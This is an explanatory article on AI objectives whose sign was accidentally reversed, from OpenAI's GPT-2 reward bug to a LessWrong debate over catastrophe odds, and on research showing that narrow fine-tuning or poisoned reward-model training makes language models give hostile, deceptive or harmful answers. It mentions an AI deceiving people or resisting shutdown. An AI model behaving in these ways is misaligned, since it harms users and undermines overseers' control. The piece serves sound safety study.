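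A second commenter doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they dislike. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, the AI has to compare eating one with not eating one. This objection is strong because a utility function represents only comparisons, so anyone who knows the order can reverse it. OpenAI's experiment also supports the objection, because the reward model learned what the labellers liked least even though they only ever picked the best of four continuations. Using one label for everything as bad as death or worse avoids the problem only if the AI can't work out the finer distinctions from other things it has learned, such as ordinary human writing.

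### Could such an error go unnoticed?

In 2020, readers of the forum LessWrong debated whether OpenAI's error made a catastrophe of this kind more likely than they had thought. One participant put the chance that an AI trained from scratch on a negated objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million. In this participant's experience, programs with such errors usually fail to learn anything. The participant argued that even if one did learn, it would behave badly long before it was clever enough to deceive people or stop them from turning it off.

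The same participant thought the error was more plausible if an AI already knew a lot about the world when someone gave it an explicit goal, but doubted that anyone would build an AI that way. GPT‑2 was somewhere between the two cases. It could write fluently before the researchers introduced a reward, and it learned quickly from the reversed reward, but it was far too weak to hide the result or resist being shut down.

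After hearing these arguments, another participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. That still seemed too high for something so terrible, especially when an extra hour reading the code might have caught the error. Neither had much data, and the first admitted stopping at one in a million mainly because they distrusted smaller probabilities.

Others worried about errors after an AI has gone into use, since many programs keep learning from new data. Suppose a database records 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and a programmer swaps the two without changing the program that learns from them. The program will start to make customers as unhappy as it can. Some readers replied that developers careful enough to build a safe AI would surely test for such an obvious error. Others answered that organisations with tests, careful staff and monitoring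 still have disasters, because each safeguard fails occasionally and sometimes they all fail together. Computing time is also expensive, so developers have good reason to let training run overnight.

Another argument was that most sign errors would do something odd rather than something terrible. A forum that sorts comments in reverse order puts the worst first, but if it only counts upvotes as downvotes, every vote lowers a comment's score and comments without votes come first. Likewise, an AI with a reversed bonus for trying new strategies would stop trying them and probably achieve nothing.

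In that example, reversing everything gave the worst result and reversing one part gave an odd one. With OpenAI's objective, reversing everything would have produced gibberish, and the worst result came from reversing only the reward while the penalty kept the text fluent. A sign error is most dangerous when it changes a system's aims but not its ability to achieve them, and we can't tell whether that has happened by counting the minus signs.

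### Fine-tuning that spreads

Training can also turn a model against its designers' wishes without a sign error. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The change seems to fall short of a full reversal of the model's values. An inverted agent would give bad answers nearly all the time, whereas in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts.

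The closest thing to a negated utility function appears in reward models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained one on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or money, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, the model never scored harmful advice above sound advice in their tests. Afterwards, it did so in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs across seven other subjects. Sound advice had originally scored an average of 37 points higher, so negating the reward function would have put harmful advice 37 points ahead, but the training put it only about 3 points ahead. Most of the shrinkage in the gap had nothing to do with harm, since training the model to score politer answers higher also cut the lead for sound advice to about 3 points. On open-ended questions, the model scored the harmful answer higher in only 17 or 37 per cent of pairs,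 depending on its training, and on a standard safety test its accuracy fell by 7 to 11 percentage points without reversing.

The effect also varies between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with the same overall rate of bad answers could differ widely in how much they deceived or discriminated. One model hardly changed. The training data needn't be harmful to produce the effect. When Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, its rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the errors became more blatant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links the effect to a persona, a character the model could already represent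 before fine-tuning. Blocking this persona during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. If that is right, the fine-tuning is more like giving an actor a different role than putting a minus sign in front of an agent's values, and the new role can share some of the old values.
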